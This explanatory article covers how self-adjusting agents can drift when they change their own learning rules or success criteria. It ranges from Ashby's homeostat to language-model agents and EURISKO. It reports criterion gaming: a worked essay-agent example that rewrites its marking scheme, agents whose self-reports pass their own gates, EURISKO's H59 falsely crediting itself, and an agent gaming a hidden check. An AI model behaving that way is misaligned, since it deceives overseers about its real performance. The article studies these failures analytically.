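# Stability of agents that adjust their own learning rules and success criteria

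## What can change in a self-adjusting agent, and what stability means

A self-adjusting agent is a system that pursues a goal and changes how it works based on the results. It may be a program, a robot or an electrical device. Most such systems change only what they do, some also change how they learn, and a few can change their criteria for success. They date back at least to British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby's homeostat of 1948, a machine that rewires itself until it is stable. The newest are programs that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent self-evolving when its own observations, actions or feedback update something that it keeps and reuses, so that its later behaviour changes.

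An agent can check a change in its behaviour against its standard, but if it changes the standard itself, it appears to have nothing left to check that change against.

### Three levels of change

An agent that writes essays for a teacher can change its behaviour by editing its essays. It can also change its learning rule, the procedure by which it changes its behaviour in response to experience. For example, it might switch from rewriting the paragraph with the lowest mark to checking every claim before rewriting anything. Finally, it may also be allowed to edit its own marking scheme, which is its success criterion, the standard or procedure that scores its results. In other systems, a reward, a test suite or a human judge serves as the success criterion.

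Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, makes nearly the same distinction, between the rules a system runs on, the mechanisms that modify those rules, and the criterion that selects among modifications. In ordinary machine learning, a network's weights are the rules, the optimiser that adjusts them is the mechanism, and the loss function (the number the optimiser is designed to reduce) is the criterion. Koch cautions that a network trained by an outside program has not modified itself, though the network and the training program together may have done so.

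A household thermostat has no learning rule to change, but it illustrates the difference between behaviour and criterion. *What is Double-Loop Learning?* explains the organisational trainer Chris Argyris's terms for this difference: heating a room to 68 degrees is single-loop learning, and changing the setting is double-loop learning.

An agent can make deep changes to itself without changing its success criteria. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes three variants of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The first adds an instruction to its own prompt to run the tests before submitting, which changes its behaviour. The second changes its learning rule by selecting more training examples that show a missed test being corrected. The third changes the procedure that revises this selection rule, replacing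 a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate rules. This is also a change to the learning rule, but one level higher. None of the three variants changes the task objective or the acceptance criteria, which are set from outside the agent.

In a language-model agent, the scaffold is the program around the model that makes it act as an agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and counts a change as self-improvement only if it lasts beyond the current task. An evaluator is a program or model that scores the agent's work. A gate is the step that accepts or rejects a proposed change. An archive is a stored collection of earlier versions that some systems use to produce new ones.

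Held-out data are test items or labels that the agent never sees while it is changing. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) froze the agent's stored material after every opportunity to update, then tested a read-only copy on episodes isolated from training. Held-out data become less useful with reuse, because each reuse can leak a little information about the test.

### How the score can rise while the essays get worse

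Suppose the marking scheme gives separate marks out of ten for substance (whether the claims are true and the argument holds) and style. The teacher cares mostly about substance, so the first scheme weights it at 80 per cent and style at 20. The gate adopts any change that raises the overall mark. The figures below are invented, and the marks for substance and style are those a careful human reader would give.

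| Step | What the agent changes | Substance | Style | Mark under the scheme in force | Mark under the first scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 1 | The essay: adds a missing argument | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 2 | The way of revising: checks claims first | 7 | 9 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 3 | The scheme: substance 20%, style 80% | 7 | 9 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| 4 | The essay, revised under the new scheme | 4 | 10 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
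| 5 | The scheme: style only | 4 | 10 | 10.0 | 5.2 |

The two right-hand columns agree up to step 2. Step 3 raises the agent's score by 1.2 marks without changing the essay. The essay gets worse at step 4, when the agent gives up three marks of substance, now worth only 0.6, for one mark of style, now worth 0.8. By step 5 the agent has a perfect score, but by the teacher's weights its essay is worse than the one it wrote before it had learned anything. This can happen without malice or a bug, because every step passed the gate as the designers built it.

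Only the last column reveals the problem, and it exists only because somebody kept the first scheme. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) recommends two comparisons of this kind. One scores a single saved version of the agent under several versions of the evaluator, to detect changes in the evaluator. The other scores successive versions of the agent under one fixed evaluator, to measure changes in the agent. The marks in this example are invented, but Pu and colleagues cite work in which model-generated code reviews became more favourable while the quality of the code went down.

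### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Even the first scheme only approximates what the teacher wants. It is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the intended goal. An agent games the criterion when it raises the score without achieving that goal. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In decision theory, it usually describes what an agent wants, but *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) uses the term for a single number that measures an agent's performance on a task. Such a performance measure is nearly always a proxy.

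Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it, which the essays can illustrate. Marks track quality imperfectly, so the essay with the top mark got it partly by luck and is slightly worse than the mark suggests (regressional). Longer essays may be better between 300 and 800 words, but this pattern does not hold at 8,000 (extremal). Good essays tend to have many references, but adding references does not make an essay good (causal). A writer who knows the marking scheme can tailor an essay to it without making the essay better (adversarial).

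How much harm follows depends on the errors in the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measured score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy. Optimising harder then means keeping only candidates in the top fraction α of scores and letting α shrink towards zero. Whether M and G remain correlated among the candidates kept depends on the tails of G and ξ, meaning how often each takes extreme values.

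*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three regimes. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, harder selection keeps finding better candidates (benign Goodhart). As the tail of the error grows heavier, the correlation either falls to zero, so that further selection is useless (weak Goodhart), or turns negative, so that further selection lowers the expected value of the goal (strong Goodhart). For example, if a marker grades ten thousand draft essays and makes only small mistakes, the ten drafts with the highest marks are good ones. If the marker can be fooled once in a thousand drafts into giving full marks to nonsense, the top ten are probably nonsense. An agent that may edit its own scheme can create such errors itself, rather than only encountering them by chance.

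### Three meanings of stability

Calling a self-adjusting agent "stable" may mean that its success criterion stays the same, that its performance on the original goal does not fall, or that it makes fewer and smaller changes until it makes none. Each of these can hold without the other two.

A fixed criterion guarantees very little by itself. If a program awards the substance mark by counting references, one point each with no upper limit, and nobody changes the rule, the agent learns to pad its essays with references and then to invent them. The essays get steadily worse, and the process never settles because the agent can always add another reference. Gong and colleagues distinguish this case, in which a fixed but biased evaluator can distort selection round after round, from evaluator drift, in which the criteria themselves change.

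Performance can be stable without either of the other kinds of stability. An agent that writes a laboratory report one week and a history essay the next may keep reworking its scheme indefinitely, while the marks the teacher gives it stay level or improve.

A process can also settle in the wrong place, as the one in the table does. Once the mark is 10.0, no change can raise it, so the gate accepts no further changes. The agent is left writing essays that the teacher rates at 5.2. From outside this may look like success, since the mark is high and nothing is changing.

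Performance on the original goal is normally what people care about. It is also the hardest of the three to observe, because someone has to keep measuring it with a method the agent has not changed.

### Who evaluates the evaluator?

Suppose the designers want to let the agent improve its marking scheme but keep out bad schemes. They need a standard for judging each new scheme. Judging a scheme by its own criteria is worthless, since a scheme that rewards only style will give a stylish essay a high mark. Judging it by the old scheme can catch this fault, since comparing 5.2 with 7.4 would rule it out. But then the old scheme, with whatever was wrong with it, still determines which changes are accepted. Using a third standard raises the same question about that standard. Koch calls this difficulty the evaluative lock.

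Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. In the twentieth century, Roderick Chisholm put it as two questions: what do we know, and how are we to decide whether we know? Answering either seems to require answering the other first. Hauptli (2009), in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on Chisholm's "The Problem of the Criterion"*, lists the ways out as the sceptics saw them: an endless regress of reasons, a circle, or some basic commitment at which the reasons stop.

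An anchor is a stopping point of this last kind, built into a machine. It is anything that is used to check the agent's revisions and that those revisions cannot alter. Two of Chisholm's options suggest forms an anchor can take. The "particularist" starts from particular cases and works out the criterion from them, as a designer might keep fifty essays with the teacher's marks and test every new scheme on them. The "methodist" starts from a criterion and judges the cases by it, like a designer who locks the first scheme. Chisholm thought that every answer begs the question, and he preferred particularism because it allowed progress. A designer's choice of anchor begs the question too, since the anchor stops the regress because somebody decided to stop there, and that decision can be a bad one.

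Without any anchor, the gate may not filter out any changes. In one arrangement tested in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), the gate accepted or rejected changes based on the agent's own report. The agent called every change an improvement, so the gate accepted them all. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that every self-improvement loop relies on some signal to replace human judgment, and that the quality of that signal limits how far the loop can improve. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) recommends keeping the answer protocol out of the agent's reach, so that measured gains reflect improvement on the task. Even *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), whose evaluators change during the search, promotes a new evaluator only after checking it against an external anchor.

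Koch argues that a criterion used as an anchor needs to stay fixed only during a given judgment, and may itself be revised later. That is true of any single judgment, but a series of sound judgments can still let the agent drift. If the gate allows a loss of 0.2 marks, because marking is noisy, and compares each version of the agent only with the one before, the essays may be 2 marks worse after ten versions although every check has passed. A comparison with the first version would have revealed the decline at the second step.

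### Why a frozen criterion can be the wrong one

Locking an agent's success criteria from the start is difficult because people seldom know their own criteria in advance. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) reports that people grading language model outputs needed criteria in order to grade, but had to grade in order to find out what their criteria were. Their standards shifted as they graded, which the paper calls criteria drift. Some participants gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with their earlier grades, so those grades are a poor guide to what they valued.

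*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar revisions among domain experts and lay users. It also raises the question of whether seeing outputs teaches people what they want or only draws their attention to the quirks of those particular outputs. The evidence so far does not settle this.

*RubricCraft* (2026) proposes looking for faults in a marking scheme by comparing many attempts at the same task. A criterion is unfair if attempts that satisfy the intent of the task fail it, as when a good essay has four paragraphs and the scheme requires five. A scheme is incomplete if attempts differ in a way that matters but that no criterion covers, such as whether their references exist. A criterion no longer discriminates if every attempt gets the same verdict. A frozen scheme may therefore be wrong, incomplete or outgrown. However, a constant verdict doesn't always mean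 that a criterion has been outgrown. If every essay passes a spelling test, the test may be useless, or it may be the reason the spelling is good. *RubricCraft* therefore treats a constant verdict as a flag and uses the purpose of the task to decide what to do about the criterion.

### Authorised change and drift

If some changes of criterion are welcome, we can't judge whether a change is good by its size. Suppose the teacher decides that the essays will now go into a newspaper and raises the weight of style to 40 per cent. The mark under the first scheme may well fall, but nothing has gone wrong, because the person responsible for the goal has authorised the change. Drift is a cumulative movement of behaviour or of the criterion away from what was originally wanted, without such a decision. It would be drift if the agent reached the same 40 per cent through a series of small edits, each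 of which raised its score.

In Chen and colleagues' model of an agent, each candidate change carries an estimate of its usefulness and, separately, the evidence that it is safe and permitted. They write that "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion", meaning that success on one task does not authorize wider reuse. They suggest that repeatedly selecting changes for usefulness alone could cause drift, but they don't claim that usefulness and safety must conflict. Gong and colleagues describe a plausible example of such drift, in which a research agent comes to prioritize publishable findings over independent replication.

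However, approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A teacher who reviews ten small edits, looking only at the latest each time, can approve them all even if she would have refused the combined change. Approval works best when she can compare each proposal with the original and the agent cannot change the approval procedure.

### Three questions for every case

The same three questions apply to a machine of 1948 and to a language-model agent of 2026.

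A description of what can change in a self-adjusting agent has to specify the level of the change. An agent may rewrite all of its code without changing its success criterion, but editing even one line of its marking scheme changes that criterion.

Something counts as fixed only if the agent is unable to alter it. A scheme that the agent has merely had no reason to edit so far could still change, so it is not an anchor in the way a locked scheme is.

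Accepting a change involves a gate, some evidence and someone with the authority to approve it. Undoing a change involves more than restoring the old file. If the teacher restores her first scheme after step 5, the agent may still have a revision method it tuned for style and a store of polished but empty essays to learn from. Gong and colleagues therefore want every accepted change to have a record of where it came from, who approved it and what later versions built on it.

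## Ashby's homeostat: a machine that rewires itself until it is stable

Ashby was director of research at Barnwood House, a psychiatric hospital in Gloucester, and he wanted to explain how a brain made of ordinary physical parts can learn to behave better. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) uses a kitten meeting its first fire as his standard case. The kitten may sniff at the fire, spit at it or walk almost into it, yet in time it learns to sit where it is neither too hot nor too cold. He argues that a process can produce this improvement without foresight if it keeps changing the behaviour while things go badly and stops when they go well. He built the homeostat to test that reasoning on a real device.

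### The four units

The homeostat consists of four electrical units. Each has a pivoted magnet that can swing to either side of a central position, and the magnets' four angles from this position are the variables that the machine holds near zero. A wire on each magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end and picks up a voltage that depends on the magnet's angle. The unit converts this voltage into an output current roughly proportional to the angle.

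Every unit sends its current to the other three and back to itself. Before an incoming current reaches the coil that turns the magnet, it passes through a commutator, which sets its direction, and a potentiometer, which sets how much of it gets through. The sixteen connections have two controls each, which makes thirty-two settings. Some combinations of settings return the magnets to the centre after a push, while others cause what Ashby calls a runaway, in which a small push grows as it travels round the circuit and the magnets swing outwards faster and faster.

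With these parts alone, an operator would have to find good settings by hand. Ashby therefore gave each unit a stepping switch that can take over from the hand controls. Each of the switch's 25 positions connects components with different values, which Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. A relay lets the switch move only when the magnet has swung about 45 degrees from the centre. While the magnet stays there, the switch moves to the next position every two or three seconds, so it goes through the random values in a fixed order. The four switches together provide 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

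### One reversed connection

In one recorded run, Ashby joined three units in a ring. He fixed the connection from unit 3 to unit 1 so that unit 3 always pushed unit 1 the opposite way. He controlled the connection from unit 2 to unit 3 by hand, and let a stepping switch set the one from unit 1 to unit 2.

| Stage | Unit 1 moves unit 2 | Unit 2 moves unit 3 | Unit 3 moves unit 1 | After a downward push on magnet 1 |
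|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Same way | Same way | Opposite way | It comes back up |
| After Ashby's reversal | Same way | Opposite way | Opposite way | It goes further down |
| After the search | Opposite way | Opposite way | Opposite way | It comes back up |

At first, pushing magnet 1 down moved magnets 2 and 3 down as well, and magnet 3 then drove magnet 1 back up. Ashby reversed the hand-controlled connection, so that pushing magnet 1 down sent magnet 3 up, which pushed magnet 1 further down. The displacement grew until the magnets crossed the limit and set off the switching, which continued until it reached a position that reversed the connection from unit 1 to unit 2. The two reversals cancelled out, and the ring corrected itself again.

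The machine could not change the connection that Ashby had reversed, so it compensated elsewhere without locating the fault. The time this takes depends on luck. When Ashby reversed the polarity of a single unit connected to itself, the first new position restored stability. When he reversed it again, three positions failed before the fourth worked.

Ashby also tried disturbances he had not thought of when he built the machine. He tied two magnets together with a light glass fibre, which made the system unstable until the switches reached a new stable setting. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because the new setting was stable only with the fibre in place.

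### Essential variables and ultrastability

Ashby defines an animal's essential variables as those closely related to its survival and so tightly linked that a marked change in one sooner or later leads to marked changes in the others. If a rat's pulse stops, its breathing soon stops and its body cools to room temperature. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one does him no harm, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 to 30 millimetres of mercury will quickly kill him. By this definition, an animal survives as long as no essential variable leaves its limits.

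Ashby defines ultrastability using the idea of a field, which is the whole pattern of movement that one wiring produces from every possible starting position. An ultrastable system discards any field that carries its variables to a limit and keeps the first one that does not. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* reproduces Ashby's later definition, from 1960, which uses two feedback loops. The first runs continuously between the system and its environment. The second is slower and intermittent, and changes how the system reacts only when certain variables pass their limits.

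Ashby compares an ordinary autopilot with a homeostat. If an engineer connects the autopilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it will increase any small roll until the aircraft crashes. A homeostat connected the same way would also increase the roll at first, but the growing roll would trigger its switches, which would step through different wirings until one levelled the plane. This assumes that such a wiring exists and that the homeostat finds it in time. Williams (2006), in *Homeostatic adaptive networks*, studied a simulated homeostat alongside models of neurons and ecosystems, and concluded that a system's ability to recover from a disturbance depends on the variety of responses it can produce.

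*Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026), which still uses Ashby's framework, describes ultrastability as second-order feedback acting on a system's own regulatory mechanisms. In the homeostat, this feedback changes the wiring, and therefore the behaviour, but not the learning rule, which is always "step the switch while the magnet is past the limit". The second loop is also not double-loop learning in Argyris's sense, because the 45-degree limit, the counterpart of the thermostat's setting, stays fixed.

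### Accepting and losing a wiring

The homeostat keeps a wiring for as long as no magnet reaches the limit. It doesn't compare wirings, so it keeps one that leaves a magnet resting at 40 degrees just as readily as one that brings it to the centre. Ashby pointed out that small random disturbances improve the selection. A knock that hardly affects a magnet near the centre may push one near the edge over the limit, so poor wirings tend to be replaced over time.

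The homeostat has no step for undoing a change, unlike later learning programs that restore an old setting when a new one does not help. If it adapts to a second environment and then returns to the first, it has to search again as though it had never been there. Ashby considered this a real difference from living brains, since a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two as a result. *Mortal Computation* (2023) describes a later extension with a memory, in which past successes bias the search and speed it up.

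The one exception occurred when Ashby repeatedly switched a connection back and forth. The machine discarded every wiring that suited only one of the two conditions and stopped at the first that suited both. But he calculated that this search would take too long with many environments. If a wiring has a one-in-ten chance of suiting any given environment, and finding one for a single environment takes a second, then finding one that suits three takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries.

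### How long a large system must search

The same difficulty arises when the number of variables grows. Suppose each of N variables has a probability p of becoming stable in any one second, independently of the others. If all of them must become stable in the same second, the average wait is 1/pᴺ seconds. If they can become stable one after another, each staying stable while the next one searches, the average wait is N/p seconds. If all of them search separately at the same time, Ashby puts the wait at roughly 1/p seconds.

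Ashby then took a thousand variables, each with an even chance of success. Succeeding all at once would take them 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries, while succeeding one after another would take 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. (Ashby printed "about 8 minutes", which does not follow from his formula, but the slip does not affect his argument.) If the variables search separately, a typical one takes two seconds and the slowest takes about eleven.

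A magnified homeostat belongs in the first group, because every unit acts on every other and a change anywhere can undo the stability the rest have reached. Ashby put the number of nerve cells in the human brain at ten billion and concluded that a brain built this way would take for ever to become stable. A system divided into wholly separate parts would stabilise quickly but could not co-ordinate them. He gave the example of a learner driver who steers towards the pavement whenever he changes gear. The learner has to stop his gear changes from disturbing his steering while still co-ordinating the two. Ashby therefore thought that large adaptive systems must be loosely joined, with parts that are independent some of the time.

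A sound criterion is not enough for a self-adjusting agent. Crossing the homeostat's limit shows that the present wiring has failed, but not which part failed or how close the whole came to success. If a thousand things have to be right before the criterion registers any improvement, the agent may never find a change that passes.

### Where the limits come from

The homeostat's fixed criterion for stability is a limit on how far each magnet can swing. Ashby chose this limit, and a relay detects when a magnet reaches it. The stepping switches can change the wiring between units but not the relay's threshold.

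In an animal, the genes do the design work that Ashby did for the homeostat. He lists six things they must supply for an ultrastable organism to develop, including which variables are essential and where the points that trigger a change of behaviour lie relative to the limits of survival. The list is short because the same rule can apply to every part of the nervous system, so the genes need not specify each connection. Ashby also argues that natural selection could build such a system gradually, since even a single mechanism that changed the behaviour of an animal in distress might improve its chances of survival.

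Natural selection is one answer to the question of who evaluates the evaluator. No animal revises its own limits, but animals with badly placed limits are more likely to die before they breed, so the limits can change over generations. The check on them therefore lies outside any individual. This correction is wasteful because it works by losing the individuals that had the wrong criterion.

Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, objects to the whole idea by asking how an essential variable can leave its limits without killing the organism, and in what sense it was essential if the organism survives. Ashby partly answers this by requiring the trigger to lie inside the lethal limit. Pain, for example, changes an animal's behaviour before an injury becomes fatal. But the trigger is then a proxy for survival, and it can be wrong in the same ways as other proxies.

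### When the limits are wrong or the sensor misreads

Animals usually spit out strychnine because it is very bitter. They go on chewing a tasteless poison because nothing they sense passes a limit. Ashby also recounts a medical report by Boyd and Nie on a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. At the age of one she fractured and dislocated her elbow and did not complain. At the seaside she crawled over rocks until the skin was gone from her hands and knees, and her mother several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. She may have been perfectly able to learn, but she lacked the pain signal that should have started the learning.

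A correct limit does not protect a system's goal if the sensor feeding it changes. Ashby shows this with a system that keeps its internal reading between 0 and 10 while it acts on some outside quantity *a*. If the sensor transmits 5*a* − 20, the reading stays in range only when *a* is between 4 and 6, so the system holds *a* near 5. If someone changes the sensor to transmit 5*a* + 5, the system will hold *a* near 0, even though its limits and the rest of its machinery are unchanged. His more practical example is a machine that moves towards bright light. With a red filter over its sensor, it heads for red places and avoids green ones, and with a green filter it does the reverse.

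An anchor therefore has to cover the whole path from the world to the limit. If an agent could not change its limits but could adjust its own sensor, it could still change what it aimed at, and its internal reading would keep looking normal.

An outsider can also use the limits to train the machine. In another run, whenever unit 2 moved the same way as unit 1, Ashby punished the machine by pushing the magnet of unit 3 past its limit. After two punishments, unit 2 moved the opposite way to unit 1, and it continued to do so in later tests. Ashby left the limits unchanged but determined what the machine learned by controlling when it crossed them.

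### Bateson's levels of learning

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson drew on the same cybernetic ideas to classify learning in animals and people. His *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972) begins with zero learning, in which errors do not alter the response. In Learning I, the learner corrects its choice within a given set of alternatives, as a rat does when it learns which way to turn in a maze. Learning II changes the process of Learning I, so that the learner divides up experience differently or chooses from a different set of alternatives. A rat that masters new mazes faster after running many of them shows Learning II. Learning III changes the process of Learning II, and Bateson doubted that any adult organism reaches Learning IV.

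Under this scheme, an ordinary thermostat shows zero learning, and the homeostat shows Learning I because it chooses among settings that Ashby supplied. A homeostat whose memory makes later searches faster shows the beginnings of Learning II.

In people, Learning II produces much of what we call character, and Bateson thought its results were very hard to correct because they confirm themselves. Someone who has learned to expect hostility treats strangers with suspicion, and the strangers' cold replies then seem to confirm the expectation. Someone who believes in magic keeps believing when a spell fails, because the belief also explains the failure. Experience can correct single mistakes without changing the premises the person uses to interpret it.

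Learning III would revise those premises. Bateson thought it was rare but sometimes happened in psychotherapy or religious conversion. He also thought attempting it was dangerous, because some people who try become psychotic. According to his double bind theory, people can come under pressure at this level when they repeatedly receive messages that contradict each other at different levels, and can neither comment on the contradiction nor leave. Visser's history of the double bind and deutero-learning (Bateson's earlier name for Learning II) shows that Bateson originally tied the two ideas closely together and that later writers separated them.

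The clinical part is speculative and concerns people, but a learner at this level is in the same position as the agent that edits its own success criteria.

### Systems that set their own goals

Second-order cybernetics, which the physicist Heinz von Foerster promoted from the 1970s, studies systems that include the observer who describes them. Ashby stood outside his machine and chose its limits. In a 1979 paper, *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, von Foerster argued that this arrangement is unsuitable when the system is a society and the observers are its members. He argued that they should be free to state their own purposes, because otherwise somebody else will decide for them.

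A machine designed this way would have no fixed standard for its behaviour, though the idea is appealing as a claim about political freedom. Suppose the homeostat's switches could also change the relay's threshold. In a runaway, the machine might find a wiring that brings the magnets back, or it might raise the threshold to the end of the magnets' travel. Either would stop the switching, but the second needs only one lucky step, and afterwards no deviation could trigger another search. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* describes the machine's changes as adaptive relative to its essential values. If those values can change to fit the behaviour, any behaviour counts as adaptive.

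People who choose their own goals still meet resistance, as a defender of von Foerster can point out. Other people object, and a person who decides that food is unimportant gets hungry. But in both cases the correction comes from something the person did not choose. It also works only for goals that conflict with bodily needs or with other people, and it may come late.

### Simulated robots with inverted vision

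Ashby thought ultrastability might explain how animals adapt to surgery. Early in the twentieth century, a researcher named Marina had cut two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eyeball and reattached them crosswise, so that the muscle that had turned the eye outwards now turned it inwards. After the wound healed, the two eyes still moved together. To explain this, Ashby had to assume that losing binocular vision disturbs the brain enough to set off changes in it.

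About half a century after the homeostat, Di Paolo built a simulation based on a similar assumption in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*. His simulated robots use a small neural network to steer towards lights. Each artificial neuron is in effect a small homeostat with its own normal range of activity. When its activity leaves that range, the connections around it start to change, and they stop changing when the activity returns.

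Di Paolo used simulated evolution to design the networks, selecting robots that both approached a long series of lights and kept their neurons within range. The robots evolved only with normal vision. He then swapped their left and right sensors, so that a robot that used to turn towards a light on its left would now turn away from it.

With their vision inverted, the robots at first lost the ability to reach the lights. In most cases this drove neurons out of range, and their connections began to change. After a long period of failure, the robots approached the lights again, although none had experienced inverted vision during its evolution. They also recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors. Di Paolo called the results promising but preliminary.

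The result is striking because a robot has no internal measure of whether it is reaching the light. Its only criterion is the activity of its neurons, which served as a proxy for reaching lights because evolution had rewarded the two together. That link may not hold in a new situation. A robot's neurons might settle back into range while it circles in the dark, and the changes would then stop, just as the essay-writing agent stopped at a perfect mark. The words "in most cases" point to another gap. If the inversion leaves a robot's neurons within their limits, the robot will not change, however far it strays from the light.

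## EURISKO: a program that rated its own rules

The homeostat could change its wiring but not its learning rule. In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began work on EURISKO, a program that could also change its own learning rules. It contained rules that wrote, edited and deleted other rules, and it kept a score of how useful each one had been. *Overview of EURISKO* (Greiner, 1981) translates the name from Greek as "I discover".

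EURISKO grew out of AM, the program Lenat wrote for his doctorate. As Johnson (1984) recounts in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to try a more general version of any concept that had few examples. AM used these to discover the counting numbers, arithmetic and the primes. After about 200 discoveries, it began producing mostly useless concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of good ones fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent. Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets and which worked poorly for numbers. He wanted the next program to find new heuristics as it moved into new subjects.

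### Units, slots and Worth

Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes how the program stores its knowledge in units, which are records divided into named slots. The unit for a concept has slots for its definition, its examples and the more general concepts above it. A heuristic is also a unit, with slots for the conditions under which it applies and the actions it takes. Because concepts and heuristics share this format, a heuristic that can generalise a mathematical concept can also generalise other heuristics and itself.

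The Worth slot holds a number from 0 to 1000. Other things being equal, EURISKO chose rules with a higher Worth. Many units also have a second score, MyWorth, which rates the unit as a piece of the program. For example, the unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, started with both scores at 500. Its Worth fell to 100 because simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to make energy guns harmless. Its MyWorth fell to 400 because the program's own records showed that it had spent time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and had found little.

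### One cycle, from task to credit

EURISKO ran three nested loops. It chose a topic, then a task within the topic, then a rule to carry out the task, and it examined the results at each level. It kept tasks on an agenda, each with a rating and a list of reasons for doing it. Before starting the top task, EURISKO rechecked the reasons for doing it, and if the task's new rating fell below that of the second task, EURISKO put it back on the agenda.

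In one run, a heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times. Under another heuristic, anything that had often succeeded was worth generalising, so EURISKO put "generalise H12" on the agenda. H12 had a preliminary test, a quick check of whether it might apply, whose conditions were joined by AND. When EURISKO reached the task, it used one of the relevant rules to create a new version, H12′, with OR in place of AND.

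H12′ passed the preliminary test much more often than H12 but was truly relevant no more often, and the test was no faster. EURISKO deleted H12′ and then wrote several rules, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One forbade replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions, another forbade generalising the preliminary test at all, and a third forbade changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were bound to be too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded how well each one worked. The first rule and a variant of the second became permanent.

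EURISKO turned this failure into a rule, whereas the homeostat kept nothing from a failed wiring. EURISKO added new rules without requiring them to pass a test first, then used their track records to decide whether to keep them.

Assigning credit also depended on records. A unit's MyCreator slot gave the name of the person who had typed it in or the heuristic that had produced it, so a valuable find could be traced to the rule behind it. Johnson reports that every MyCreator slot contained Lenat's name when EURISKO began work on the war game, and that more and more contained the names of heuristics as the program ran.

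### The rule that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see why it was so good. After watching it closely, they found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to that conjecture's list of discoverers.

Only the attribution was false. The conjectures were real and their scores may have been fair, so checking their quality would have missed the problem. Unlike the agent in the essay example, which rewrote its marking scheme, H59 left the scheme alone and altered the records that the scheme relied on, much as a coloured filter over a sensor redirected Ashby's light-seeking machine. This can happen without any intention to cheat. If a program generates many rules and favours those with the most credit, a rule that happens to write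 its own name in the right place will be ranked highest.

During what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", EURISKO produced another faulty heuristic, a rule for deleting all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. The rule was itself machine-made, and Lenat credits luck that EURISKO chose it as one of the first to delete. Had EURISKO reached it later, it could already have deleted H12's hard-won successors and much else.

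### What Lenat put out of reach

Lenat found it particularly hard to prevent tricks like H59's. The rules had full access to EURISKO's code, which would have included any safeguard he added. (In 2025 an agent called the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed a check even though its designers had hidden the check from it.) He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

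This protected code is an anchor, but Lenat describes it in one sentence and does not list its contents. It presumably covered how discoveries were credited, but it is unclear how much of the scoring it covered.

Lenat left the main control loop open to change, storing it as ordinary units so that EURISKO could improve it, but every attempt to let it do so produced bugs. EURISKO had slightly more success with smaller pieces of its code. It correctly conjectured that one of the equality tests in the programming language Lisp was a stricter version of another, and began substituting one for the other in its own code. Most of the substitutions were useless or harmful, but a few were improvements. EURISKO also isolated the concept of Lisp's atoms, the basic symbols of the language, and could then wreck its own environment by overwriting parts of them, which Lenat also found hard to prevent.

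EURISKO ran overnight, and every morning, after about twelve hours of machine time, Lenat also went through the results by hand. He removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded "those he understood and liked". A high Worth could therefore mean that a rule had worked, that it had gained credit it did not deserve, or that Lenat approved of it. Greiner, who helped to build the language underlying EURISKO, wrote in 1981 that nearly everything in the program was explicit and easy to modify, but that the user still made almost all the significant changes.

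During a run, the user could only make requests. If someone asked to change a concept, EURISKO put the request on its agenda with a very high but finite priority. Lenat's authority over the program came from his ability to edit it between runs.

### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction game whose players design a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship had about 50 parameters, most with roughly ten possible values, and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships. The battles needed little tactical skill, so the outcome depended largely on the designs.

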